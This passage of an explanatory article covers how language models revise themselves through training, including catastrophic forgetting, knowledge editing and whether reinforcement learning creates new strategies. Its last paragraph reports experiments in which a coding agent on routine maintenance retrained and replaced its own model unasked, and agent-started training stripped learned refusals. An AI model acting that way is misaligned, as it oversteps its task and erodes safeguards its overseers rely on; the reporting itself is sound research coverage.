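The marks in every row come from outside the model. Researchers have also tried rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer or for being confident, but Zweiger and colleagues argue that these methods are limited by the model's existing ability to judge answers. They would also reinforce any mistake the model makes consistently. In their survey, Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, but deteriorates elsewhere.

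### Why changing one habit disturbs others

Training can damage a model's older skills, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the same weights affect many behaviours, while the rewards cover only the practice problems. A model that has learned to convert units might start converting the cups in a recipe to millilitres when nobody asked. If no practice problem involves recipes, the training doesn't penalize this mistake.

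Zweiger and colleagues measured forgetting by having SEAL learn a series of passages one after another. Accuracy on earlier passages fell gradually with each update but never collapsed. They suggest penalizing updates that harm earlier tasks, or allowing only changes that don't interfere with them.

The damage can extend to self-monitoring. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR-style training often makes models more accurate but much less well calibrated. This may be because the model trains only on reasoning that succeeded, with no examples where it should have been uncertain. A system that revised itself this way could lose some of the calibration it needs to guide its next revision.

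How a model learns affects how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with *supervised finetuning*, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. Models forgot more the further training had shifted their outputs on the new task. Reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's old behaviour. With reinforcement learning, the model with the unit problem would write more of the conversions it already wrote occasionally. Imitating a textbook's conversions would also require it to pick up the textbook's wording and layout, which would move it further from where it started.

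### Can anyone change just one thing?

*Knowledge editing* tries to avoid such damage by making small, targeted changes, usually to facts. Some methods look for the weights that hold a fact and change them directly. Others train the model on the fact along with statements that follow from it. SEAL takes the second approach. Training on the passage alone barely improved its model's answers, which shows why the extra statements are useful.

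A heuristic is harder to edit because it isn't tied to one subject, such as a person or a city. Fan and colleagues' experiments suggest when a local change is enough. They overwrote eight rows of one table of weights with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the original model only that some values were corrupt. It found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its table and capped the extreme values there, but it also capped them in 19 undamaged tables.

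This repair raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55.0%. The other changes were tiny and intended to help, but they lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

The full repair also restored most of the copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested it only on text. So one small change can have wide effects, good or bad. The fault in this case was in one place, but the model's most successful edit to its own undamaged weights raised one setting in every layer of a certain type. Habits learned in training are probably spread out more like this. The test problems for that edit came from the same collection as the practice problems, so they can't show whether it harmed other skills.

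### Does reinforcement learning create new strategies?

The model with the unit problem sometimes converted units before training, and training made it do so more often. Some researchers think reinforcement learning rarely does more than make a model's existing behaviors more frequent.

They compare models before and after training by how many problems they can solve in k tries, a measure called *pass@k*. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

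pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on a single try, which gives it about a 92% chance of solving each one at least once in 128 tries. If training raises its single-try chance to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average success rate rises from 2% to 40% with one try but falls from about 92% to 50% with 128 tries.

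*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's answers to 25 hard questions it had got right, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the questions.

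Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a small model knew. It had to solve arithmetic puzzles in an invented notation, some by carrying out a series of steps and others by undoing them. One version learned only to work forwards, another only to work backwards, and a third learned both but chose between them at random. All three started at about 80% accuracy. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the first two levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the third got at least 95% right because it had learned which strategy suited which puzzle. The strategies became somewhat more reliable, but no new ones appeared.

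The changes can also be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had an untrained model answer hard competition problems, but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The mixture scored 18.4%, compared with 10.0% for the untrained model and 19.3% for the trained one. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

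By contrast, in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested a 4-billion-weight model on programming puzzles in a language they had made up. It solved none of them in 128 tries, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them, including ones it hadn't practised on. In related experiments on simulating bouncing balls, models coped with harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

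Combining familiar skills may produce something new. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small model learned basic skills separately, then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on a test with no prior examples of the task, compared with 10.5% for a model trained directly on combined problems.

Cai and colleagues also exceeded the original model's limits, but with a teacher's help. In each of three rounds, they found problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new strategies presumably came from the teacher.

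These results conflict less than they seem to. With a right-or-wrong reward, training can only reinforce what the model already produces, so it mostly changes how often and where the model uses each strategy. To go beyond that, training must reward partial progress or help the model reach the right answer. Most of the evidence comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, and larger models may explore better.

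The dispute matters less for self-revision than one might expect. If a model used to check units in 2% of its answers and now checks them in 95%, it has revised its rule for choosing between methods, even if it hasn't invented a new method. People in the strategy-selection experiments made the same kind of progress.

### What about models in use?

People often say that deployed LLMs can't revise themselves. This is right about a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it.

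It is less clearly right about the larger system that produces the model. A developer can collect failures, turn them into practice problems and train the next version on them. That system revises heuristics stored in weights, and models do a growing share of its work. Chen and colleagues cite an Anthropic essay, according to which Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026, while people still chose which research problems to work on. But a mistake by the trader's model doesn't start this process, and she may wait months for a new version, which may not fix the mistake.

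Little is public about whether any frontier product updates its weights as people use it. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what the labs publish, which probably leaves out the most advanced work. A product that seems to learn a user's preferences may not be updating its weights, because the scaffold could be saving notes and loading them into the context.

Anyone with an open-weight model's weights and enough computing power can have the model retrain itself, and an agent might do so without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although nobody had told it to train anything. Irregular also found that training started by an agent can remove a model's learned refusals. Fan and colleagues recommend testing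 every self-modified model for safety as well as performance, and having a person approve it before use.
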